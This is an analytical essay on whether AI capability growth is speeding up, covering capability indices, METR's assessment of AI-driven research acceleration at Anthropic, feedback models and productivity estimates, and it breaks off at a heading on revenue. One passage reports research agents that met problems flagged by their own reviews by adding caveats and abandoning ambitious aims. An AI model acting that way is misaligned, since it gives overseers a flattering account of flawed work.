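On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a hypothetical test with a difficulty of 2.09 and a slope of 4, they would score 12%, 50% and 90%. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 would get nearly the same score on a much easier test, and all three would score close to zero on a much harder one, so the index needs tests of many difficulties.

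The formula contains neither dates nor compute. Even so, the capability of the leading models has risen along a fairly straight line, by about 0.55 units a year. Within a family of models built in the same way, capability also rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute F:

C = k ln F + b

Better algorithms raise b. If E is algorithmic efficiency, b can be written as k ln E plus a constant, so C equals k ln(F × E) plus the same constant, where F × E is effective compute. When the index rises by the same amount each year, effective compute is therefore growing exponentially.

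Ho and Denain's team estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Meta's LLaMA models. A rise of 0.55 a year then corresponds to effective compute growing about 26-fold a year. They estimate that algorithms contribute sixfold, which leaves about 4.5-fold for training compute, close to the growth Epoch AI measured separately. The agreement is reassuring but may be luck, since their range for algorithms runs from no gain to fiftyfold. The formula also assumes that efficiency gains are equally large at every scale, which the LSTM experiments contradict.

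The index also matches time horizons fairly well. The best conversion is horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58), which accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Linear growth in the index therefore means exponential growth in the horizon, measured in hours, and the horizon can grow faster than exponentially only if the index accelerates.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that any such scale measures capability itself. He argues that test results can establish that one model is better than another, but that one extra point need not mean the same improvement everywhere on the scale. That seems right, and it limits what a bend in the index could prove. The index can still show whether effective compute or task length has begun to grow faster, as long as the conversions to those quantities hold.

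### Testing the index for a change of pace

Ho and Denain's team looked for acceleration by fitting two connected straight lines to capability over time. In the best fit, the slope changed in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 a year before then and 0.689 a year afterward, or 1.95 times as fast. By their conversion, the doubling time of the horizon fell from 6.4 months to 3.3, which is close to what METR found by a different method.

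The result narrowly missed the twofold threshold for declaring an acceleration. On synthetic data with no acceleration, the test still reported one 38% of the time on average. But it usually detects a real doubling of the pace within two or three months. It is therefore more useful for deciding what to investigate than for establishing that progress has accelerated.

The most likely cause of the change in growth rate is the arrival of reasoning models. Every model that set a new record on the index after October 2024 was a reasoning model, although the fitted change comes a few months before the first of them. The test allows only one such change, so it could not detect a rate that keeps rising.

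Longer records suggest that the growth rate is constant. In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025), Douglas and Verstyuk combined many machine-learning tests into their own index and compared it with patents and publications. Most of these measures grew exponentially at roughly constant rates over long periods. The study came out in January 2025, so it provides little evidence about reasoning models.

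Orban's *Jolting Technologies* (2025) proposes that AI capabilities grow superexponentially and offers a method for detecting such growth. Orban tried the method only on simulated data, leaving a test on real data until better records exist. He describes the effect as a positive third derivative, meaning that acceleration itself increases. Ordinary exponential growth also has a positive third derivative, so the test would have to use the logarithm of performance to distinguish superexponential growth from exponential growth.

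### The Mythos Preview jump

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. How big an improvement it was depends on the test. Epoch AI made a special version of the index from about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of which involve turning software flaws into working attacks. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on that version. A graph by the writer Ramez Naam, which Marcus cites, shows it close to the trend on the general index. These results can both be right, because a large improvement in one speciality has only a small effect on a score that covers dozens of tests.

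Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that much of Anthropic's recent acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. A company that catches up must improve faster than the leaders, even if the leaders never speed up.

In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic's own capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A single jump at Mythos, with the same growth rate before and after, might produce a similar figure. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi accepts that this was a valid reading of the public models, but argues that it fails once the chart includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.

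*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), by an anonymous forum user, redraws METR's chart in several ways to see how much the choice of line matters. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. If the steeper slope starts ten weeks later, to give researchers time to use the new model, it is 1.69 times the old one. Both fits still show some acceleration, but less than 1.9-fold. The error bars are large enough that dprkay doesn't rule out noise.

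These figures are also hard to reconcile with METR's horizons. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the general index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. One of the Mythos trend lines that dprkay discusses rises 29 points a year. If Anthropic's index has about the same scale, the horizon should double every two months, but METR measured a doubling time of 3.6 months across all companies. Either Anthropic was partly catching up, as Naam says, or the rule no longer works for the strongest models.

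Taken at face value, two jumps in the pace of improvement are the best empirical evidence so far for superexponential growth. The pace on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in spring 2024, and the pace on Anthropic's index roughly doubled again after October 2025. That gives three periods, each faster than the last, as a continually rising rate would produce. But the second doubling is based on one company's models, several of them unreleased, and it doesn't yet appear in METR's time horizons for public models.

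## Is AI now speeding up its own improvement?

Anthropic's index has risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as it did before, and METR's best guess is that most of the speedup now comes from AI doing AI research. If so, AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, but the growth rate will keep rising only if AI's help increases faster than the remaining problems get harder.

### The condition for feedback

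Let A be the level of AI software, measured as algorithmic efficiency, and let R be the research effort that goes into improving it. Economists who study innovation often use an equation of this form, leaving out a constant:

dA/dt = A^(1 − b) R^l

The exponent l is usually below 1, because people who work on the same problems at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent b measures how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

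growth rate of A = R^l / A^b

If effort stays constant, growth slows. With b = 0.5, the growth rate halves by the time the software is four times as good. Steady growth needs steadily increasing effort. At that steady rate, the software doubles r times for each doubling of effort, where r = l/b.

Now suppose AI supplies the effort, so that R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate becomes A^(l − b). It rises if r is greater than 1, stays constant if r equals 1, and falls if r is less than 1. Each doubling of the software doubles the research workforce, so everything depends on whether the next doubling needs more or less than twice the effort. (The difference l − b is the ε of the earlier feedback equation, so r above 1 gives hyperbolic growth.)

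Research also needs computers to test ideas on, which makes the condition stricter. Let L be the thinking that goes into research and K the compute for experiments, and suppose they combine as R = L^s K^(1 − s), a Cobb–Douglas function. If AI does the thinking and K stays fixed, R grows only as A^s, and the growth rate of software becomes proportional to A^(sl − b). That rate rises only if s × r is greater than 1. METR researcher Kwa (2026) sets s at 0.55, using a rough split by Ryan Greenblatt of the safety group Redwood Research. With that value, r has to exceed 1.82.

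The next table shows how long each doubling of the software takes, compared with the one before, if l is 0.6.

| r | AI's thinking is the only input | Experiments also need compute, which stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 187% | 225% |
| 0.8 | 111% | 134% |
| 1.2 | 93% | 113% |
| 2 | 81% | 98% |
| 3.6 | 74% | 89% |

At r = 1.2, software improves faster and faster in one column and more and more slowly in the other.

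In reality compute isn't fixed, and Kwa estimates that it grows about threefold a year. Suppose experiment compute triples every year, r is 1.2, and the chips that run the AI researchers stay the same. A constant human workforce would improve software 1.8-fold a year. With AI researchers instead, the growth rate would climb towards 5.7-fold a year and then level off. More chips for the AI researchers would make this increase larger, but wouldn't make the growth rate keep rising. Feedback that is too weak to sustain acceleration can therefore still cause one large, permanent increase in the growth rate, and for a while this looks the same as the start of sustained acceleration.

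The Cobb–Douglas form also assumes that extra thinking can always make up for missing experiments. If thinking and compute are instead strong complements (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, with equal weights), an infinite supply of AI researchers with a fixed set of computers would only double effective effort, so no value of r could keep growth accelerating without more hardware.

### Estimates of the returns

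The published estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, in work for Forethought, estimated r at around 1.2 when AI takes over AI research, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They guessed that full automation had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. Epoch AI had earlier estimated r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, whose developers keep unusually good records. Chess programs may be a poor guide to language models, but nobody has a long, clean record of research effort at the AI labs.

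In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether research labor can replace compute. Their basic model implied that it can. Their second model, which assumed that useful experiments need more compute as the leading AI models grow, implied that the two are complements. The same data therefore support either a software explosion or a hard bottleneck, depending on whether useful experiments have to grow with those models.

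The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that advocates of runaway growth have not justified their central assumption. He points out that good ideas get harder to find and that research slows to the pace of whichever step is hardest to speed up. One of his examples is the 18-fold rise in the number of researchers needed to sustain Moore's law.

That example is weaker than it looks, because the condition allows for diminishing returns. Chip density doubled about 21 times over the period, while the number of researchers doubled about four times, so r was roughly 5. If each doubling of density had also doubled the number of researchers, as AI software might, progress would have sped up enormously. Chips couldn't add researchers this way because they don't design their successors by themselves.

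Thorstad's point about bottlenecks seems harder to answer, because some of the most valuable algorithms are clearly better only at large scale. Also, r may not stay constant. Software with plenty of easy improvements left could have an r of 3 now and 0.5 after a few more doublings.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best direct evidence of feedback is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the assessment for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they conducted about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They also examined test scores for unreleased models and records of training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount and AI use.

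METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main published measurement is the 1.9-fold increase in the growth of Anthropic's index (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express reports that three of the models used in that measurement are unreleased and finished training between July and October. METR repeated the calculation with other methods, tests and sets of models, and got results from 1.1 to 2.9.

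METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It thinks other non-AI factors probably contributed when the speed-up began in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it today. The index is now growing 1.9 times as fast as before. If METR's guess is right, Anthropic would be progressing only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

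Some of the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI are public. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, notes that it began around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. One researcher told METR that people had found promising directions because they "can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". According to Anthropic's figures, the share of the company's research that Claude did from start to finish, under human supervision, rose from almost none in early 2026 to about a quarter by August. AI still can't make the most important contributions to training a model by itself, though researchers described early signs that it soon might.

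METR saw no sign that algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute would block further progress within twelve months. This matters because a shortage of experiment compute is the most likely reason for the feedback condition to fail. But METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more detail, and it is not confident in its conclusion. The forecast also covers only a year, which is too short to rule out a later drop in r.

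Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its estimates of algorithmic progress and its analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

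Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities. One member of the METR team had received and declined a job offer from the company, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR disclosed both facts, which suggests it is being honest, but the data is still missing.

Anthropic has its own threshold for this kind of acceleration. The company crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the speed-up at less than twofold. Rodriguez reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it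 plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has crossed the threshold, partly on the basis of what it expects from its next models.

### Could the doubling be an illusion?

Rodriguez recounts a simpler explanation for the index result from the philosopher Toby Ord. Mythos came from a much bigger training run than its predecessors, and such runs tend to bring a one-off jump. After allowing for the jump, Ord found that progress had sped up only about 1.4 times. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR relied mainly on the redacted evidence, and that the test scores are just the part the public can see. Ord's correction weakens the public evidence for a doubling, but the redacted evidence might still support one.

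METR's own numbers give some support to Naam's argument that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. When METR included models from every developer, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' are. METR also mentions that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later improvement look like acceleration. This point is in METR's list of possible errors, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

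METR notes that the index has also sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects. Scores on mathematics tests, for instance, have not accelerated much, although AI has begun to prove famous conjectures. For now, the public evidence seems to best support a speed-up of between 1.4-fold and twofold. Anthropic's admission about its threshold favours the higher end.

### From lines of code to the pace of research

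Another way to estimate AI's contribution is to start from researchers' output. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into its software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa worked out what this would mean for research.

Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, AI helps only with code, and coding and other work combine in a Cobb–Douglas function. Eight times as much code then raises research output per person by a factor of 8^0.5 = 2.83. With Greenblatt's split between labour and compute, the overall pace of research and development rises by a factor of 2.83^0.55 = 1.77.

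The result depends little on how well code and other work substitute for each other. Kwa varied this assumption from poor substitutes to good ones, and output per researcher stayed between 2.75 and 2.91. If other work were a serious bottleneck, researchers would spend more of their time on it and less on coding. They could then have merged eight times the code only if AI had made coding far more than eight times as fast. That speedup would free enough time for other work to make up most of the loss from the bottleneck.

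The value of the code matters much more. The next table lists Kwa's estimates for several cases and the result of applying the same exponent of 0.55 to each.

| Assumption about the eightfold rise in code | Output per researcher | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| New code is as valuable as old code | 2.83 times | 1.77 times |
| AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code | 2.33 to 2.66 times | 1.59 to 1.71 times |
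| The same, and AI's code is also 1.83 times as wordy | 1.84 to 2.08 times | 1.40 to 1.50 times |
| New code is as valuable, and AI speeds up other work by 30% | 3.22 times | 1.90 times |

Kwa's central guess is that AI raises output per researcher to about 2.5 times what it was, which would make the overall pace about 1.7 times as fast. He says colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Researchers may also write code because AI makes it fun, or build tools they could easily have done without.

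Asking people how much AI helps them is no more reliable. In METR's experiment in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%. Today's tools are much better, but METR (2026) had trouble repeating the experiment because many developers refused to work without AI. Those who took part probably gained less from AI than those who stayed away, so the new result is weak evidence of how large the gain has become.

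Staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model told METR that AI made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. With Kwa's exponent, a twelvefold gain would make overall progress almost four times as fast, about twice the speedup METR measured. Either the staff overestimate their gains, or extra labour speeds up progress less than the formula implies.

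Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that labour does contribute less. If effective compute grows twice as fast while training compute grows at its old rate, software has to make up the difference. If software used to supply two thirds of the growth, on a log scale, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. If it supplied half, it would have to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty. She gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, so labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.

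Researchers who work faster also use up the easier discoveries sooner. In the equation for the growth rate, R^l has to rise to keep up with A^b just to hold the growth rate at its new level. Cotra estimates that after several months of faster progress, the necessary speed-up in labour may have risen to about tenfold. Other forecasters start from different assumptions and estimate that a much smaller or much larger speed-up is needed.

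| Whose estimate | Speed-up in researchers' work needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|
| Kwa, using Greenblatt's split | 3.5 times |
| Redwood Research | about 5 times |
| AI Futures Project's model, as Redwood Research understands it | about 8 times |
| Cotra | 4 to 9 times at first, perhaps 10 by now |
| Anthropic, as Redwood Research understands it | about 40 times |

The figures for Redwood Research, the AI Futures Project and Anthropic come from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which argues that a fortyfold speed-up would yield far more than a doubling. The figures in this column differ by up to a factor of ten. Depending on which figure is right, a company whose researchers work five times as fast has either more than doubled its pace or barely changed it. This spread is the main reason evidence about productivity can't settle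 how strong the feedback is.

### Google DeepMind sees no significant speed-up

Even if AI assistance has doubled the pace at Anthropic, it may not have done so at its largest rivals. In its October 2026 safety report on the Gemini 4 Argon model, Google DeepMind said it had found no significant overall acceleration of its AI research. The details below come from a Russian news report, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026).

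DeepMind's internal index, which combines 92 tests, had risen by 0.118 points a month since 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and compute. AI wrote over 75% of the company's production code, and the share of code changes that staff delegated entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. People still chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out what had gone wrong in training.

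The rise from 0.091 to 0.118 is a 1.3-fold speed-up, which is also the low end of METR's range for Anthropic. An acceleration of that size could easily be hidden by noise in the index over about half a year, so DeepMind's result is weak evidence against a modest speed-up there and stronger evidence against a doubling. The report also drew on a survey of only 12 senior leaders and specialists.

Google's leaders have made stronger claims than the company's data support. Co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was starting recursive self-improvement, with Gemini helping to create the next Gemini. In an interview that The News International published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. He gave no figure comparable to METR's. Even if AI is a major factor in progress, progress may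 not be speeding up, because AI may only be offsetting the growing difficulty of research.

Anthropic may be using AI more heavily or more effectively than DeepMind. Naam's explanation, that Anthropic was catching up, fits the contrast equally well. A laboratory already at the frontier has nobody to catch up with, so another outside assessment on the scale of METR's, at Google or OpenAI, could help distinguish the two explanations.

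### One step up, or a rate that keeps rising?

METR compared the index's slope before October 2025 with its slope afterwards, and two slopes can't show whether progress is still speeding up. If Anthropic's pace jumped to 1.9 times its old rate in October 2025 and stayed there, the company would make 1.9 years of historical progress each year. If the pace instead rose steadily from the old rate and averaged 1.9 times that rate over the first year, it would reach about 2.8 times the old rate by October 2026 and 4.6 times a year later. The company would make 3.7 years of historical progress between those two dates.

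Some signs point to a continuing rise. METR says it might be underestimating the acceleration, and one reason it gives is evidence that certain growth rates have recently increased further. The blogger thezvi notes that adding the newest internal models raised the estimated speed-up on Anthropic's index from about 1.7 to 1.9. But the difference between the two estimates is small compared with their uncertainty, and they cover mostly the same models.

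Kwa reports a longer series for code output per person, which was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Under the same formula, these figures imply overall speed-ups of about 1.3, 1.6 and 1.8. The speed-up grew in both quarters of 2026, but by less in the second. Code counts from only three quarters are weak evidence, and the smaller rise may mean only that AI was by then writing almost all the code.

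AI's help could still be growing even if progress held steady at the higher pace. Cotra's argument implies that the help must keep increasing just to offset the harder problems. In the model with growing compute, too, AI's contribution keeps rising while the growth rate approaches a limit. So AI could be improving itself even if faster-than-exponential growth turned out to be temporary.

Anthropic's own decisions will complicate the test. In an essay on 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider can verify either promise. If the index rises more slowly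 in 2027, the cause could be weaker feedback or a deliberate delay, and it will be hard to tell which without access to internal records.

### How the forecasts changed

METR's assessment strongly influenced forecasters, including some who had expected a much smaller speed-up. Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, and afterwards admitted he had been seriously wrong. He now says the assessment makes superintelligence within one to two years seem much more likely.

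The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts twice within a year. In December 2025 it used a new model to forecast an AI that could automate coding in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034, according to *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026). These dates were about four years later than those in *AI 2027*, partly because the new model included limits on electricity, data-centre construction and chips.

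*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, moved the project's forecasts much earlier. All of the project's forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress a great deal. Before the update, the forecaster with the earliest date gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The forecasters' estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 now range from 35% to 65%.

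Their main evidence is the estimate that AI has already sped up research at one laboratory. Greenblatt's change of mind and Cotra's extrapolation depend on the same estimate, so their agreement adds little independent support. To get from a doubled pace to superintelligence within a year or two, the pace must also keep rising, or at least stay high while each new discovery gets harder. METR's assessment makes that more plausible, but nobody outside Anthropic can yet see enough of the data to estimate r.

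## Do the gains carry over to work that people are paid for?

Faster AI research matters to the claim about paid work only if the resulting models do more of that work. Models have become much better at paid work since 2025, but no measure yet shows growth that keeps speeding up, and some measures cover only one or two dates. Revenue did grow faster each year for a while, mostly because one company was overtaking another.

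### Deliverables judged by professionals

OpenAI introduced GDPval in September 2025 to test how well models produce ordinary professional work, such as legal briefs and nursing care plans. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and a typical task takes a person about seven hours. Other members of the same occupation then compare a model's work with a human's, without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

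The best model at the launch, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. OpenAI's own models cover a longer period.

| Model | Released | Wins or ties | Odds (wins and ties per loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 12.4% | 0.14 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 38.8% | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 70.9% | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.0% | 4.9 |

The odds have no maximum, so they are a fairer test of the trend's shape than the score. They doubled about every seven months at first, then sped up sharply to every two months, then slowed slightly to every three, but the last two rates were each measured over only a few months. In GDPval, the model also gets all the instructions and files at the start, so the test leaves out a large part of many jobs.

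The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released a month later, is much harder. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as animation, architecture and data analysis, which took the freelancers 29 hours on average. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. Manus, the best agent at first, passed on 2.5% of the projects, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on 3.75%.

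Those percentages represent six and nine projects, a difference that could easily be luck, so we can't infer anything about growth from them. They also predate the much stronger agents of late 2026. They do show how much results depend on which paid work is tested. In the same autumn, the best models matched professionals in nearly half of GDPval's comparisons but finished one freelance project in forty.

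Other tests of professional work have appeared since. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* lists 56.3% on AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, and 70.9% on the Vals Index. Each score comes from a single date, so neither shows how fast performance is improving. On a coding test called SWE-sweep, the model scored 12.8% with a minimal set of tools and 39.0% with Google's own. An employer would see that as a threefold improvement, although the model hadn't changed.

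### What agents do inside OpenAI and Google

Some AI companies now publish how well agents do on their own staff's work. For the September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI classifier reviewed researchers' sessions with coding agents, judged whether the agent did what the researcher wanted, and estimated how long a person would have needed. OpenAI leaves out sessions with an uncertain outcome, which probably removes much of the most open-ended work. More than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person 4–8 hours still needed someone to step in at least once.

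OpenAI updated the success rates in November. The last two rows of the table are rough estimates based on those rates. They come from drawing METR's success curve through the two published rates, with each group of tasks placed at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
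| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these data to argue that the famous charts are badly misleading about real work. He finds that agents with an 80% success rate can handle tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolations from test scores gave roughly 6 and 9 hours, which are 41 and 33 times longer, and the original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high. He adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

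The rough calculation supports his claim about the level, but the result for growth depends on the success rate used. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than the 3.6-month doubling METR measured on its own tasks. The 80% horizon hardly moved, and at that pace would take about 19 months to double.

The 80% figure is fragile, though, because it is far shorter than the tasks used to estimate it. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper and the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes, with a doubling time of about six months. OpenAI tracks other task lengths and more months, so Naam's own estimate should be steadier than this one. Still, I would put more weight on his finding about the level than on his finding about growth.

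The forecasters also have a good reply about the level. METR bases its task lengths on how long skilled people who are new to the code take, and it had estimated that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Naam acknowledges this. After allowing for the full factor of ten, the remaining gaps are 3.3 and 4.1 times, or about two doublings, which would take six or seven months on METR's trend. This reply helps the forecasters only if horizons on real work grow as fast as horizons on tests.

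The gains may not carry over to paid work. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025. As a rule of thumb, the 80% horizon doubles with every five points, so at that rate it should double every 3.7 months. The doubling times of six and 19 months are both considerably longer.

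A second difficulty is that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate, as OpenAI warned, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Agents succeed on 79% of jobs that involve monitoring a training run, but on only 25% of those that involve writing code to run finished models. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of job, and monitoring grew from one fifth of the total to two fifths, the average success rate would rise from 36% to 47% with no improvement in the agents. But researchers have also been delegating more high-level work, and harder requests would hide some of the progress.

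An agent also doesn't have to be reliable to be valuable. OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 40% of their team's staff and 30% of its computing power. That fits METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has sped up. People who check the results can gain a lot from an agent that fails half the time, but customers who want the work done unsupervised can't. Naam's numbers are most relevant to those customers.

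According to Naam, Google's evidence on task length covers only one period, so it can't show growth. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) puts the share of Google's new code written by AI at 25% in 2024, 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026. The share rose by equal steps, but the amount of AI code per line of human code tripled twice, from a third of a line to one and then to three. The second tripling seems to have been quicker, which would make the growth faster than exponential. In October, Google DeepMind still put its share at "over 75%". These figures measure how much code Google lets AI write, not the quality of that code.

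Spending on agents at OpenAI is no easier to interpret. At list prices, the median researcher's daily agent use was worth over $600 in mid-August. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives $1,500 for September and $2,400 for October, so percentage growth slowed. Over the same months, daily use at the 90th percentile rose from over $7,000 to $11,000 and then $23,000, so percentage growth sped up.

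### The developers who thought they were faster

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which sixteen experienced open-source programmers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to save them 24% of their time and believed afterwards that it had sped them up, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

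The slowdown did not recur in METR's second trial, which began in August 2025. For programmers who had also taken part in the first trial, AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For new recruits, the estimated cut was 4%. Both estimates are probably too low, because many programmers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

In the first trial, the returning programmers' work took 1.19 times as long with AI as without it. In the later trial, it took 0.82 times as long. Their speed with AI, relative to their speed without it, had therefore risen by a factor of about 1.45. Measurements at two dates can't show whether such gains are speeding up.

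The gap between believed and measured gains has persisted more than the slowdown has. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that Anthropic's researchers put their median gain from Opus 4.6 at twofold in February 2026, and their average gain from Mythos Preview at fourfold soon afterwards. Ryan Greenblatt estimated the true gain at about 1.6-fold. His estimate is also a judgement, because nobody has repeated the randomised trial on those researchers, but the first trial is a good reason to distrust the higher number.

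### Work that is hard to check

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A task is verifiable if someone can easily check the result, as when a program must pass a set of tests. Developers can train models intensively on such tasks because they provide the clear signal of success that reinforcement learning needs. Lee points out that in a real workplace the goal may change halfway through a project, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good.

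The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the research questions of two unpublished AI papers. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the original researchers rejected both the agents' papers. The agents proposed some impressive directions but dropped them after testing them on poor or synthetic data, and they gave up their most ambitious aims within a day. When their own automated reviews found the problems the experts later raised, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach.

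Both runs also ended with more than half of the money for AI use unspent, although the agents could see how much was left. METR's tests would mostly miss that kind of failure. Witkin quotes METR's admission that few of its tasks require careful use of a limited resource.

Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Because the result describes only one moment, it is evidence that a chasm exists but not that it is growing.

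OpenAI's breakdown by type of work doesn't fit the idea neatly either. Agents succeeded on 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analysis tasks, both of which are hard for a program to mark, but on only 25% of tasks involving code for running models. This may be because the classifier passes a plausible memo more readily than a program that crashes, or because the coding tasks were harder.

We have better evidence of how reliability has changed over time. Reliability here means whether an agent does the same job equally well every time, copes with small changes, knows when it has failed and avoids disasters. In the keynote talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan reports that accuracy "shot up" over about two years of models from three leading companies, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. The size of that gain again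 depends on the unit, because a five-point rise halves the failures if it starts from 90% but cuts them by only a tenth if it starts from 50%.

Narayanan also estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work to begin with. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing, maintaining and taking responsibility for it. If AI did the coding instantly and nothing else changed, the whole job would go only 1.5 times as fast, no matter how quickly scores on coding tests rose. Further growth in finished software would have to come from the other two thirds. A commenter on Todd's essay similarly argues that a junior programmer who becomes good at tasks lasting several weeks isn't thereby ready to plan and lead a million-line project.

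### Revenue

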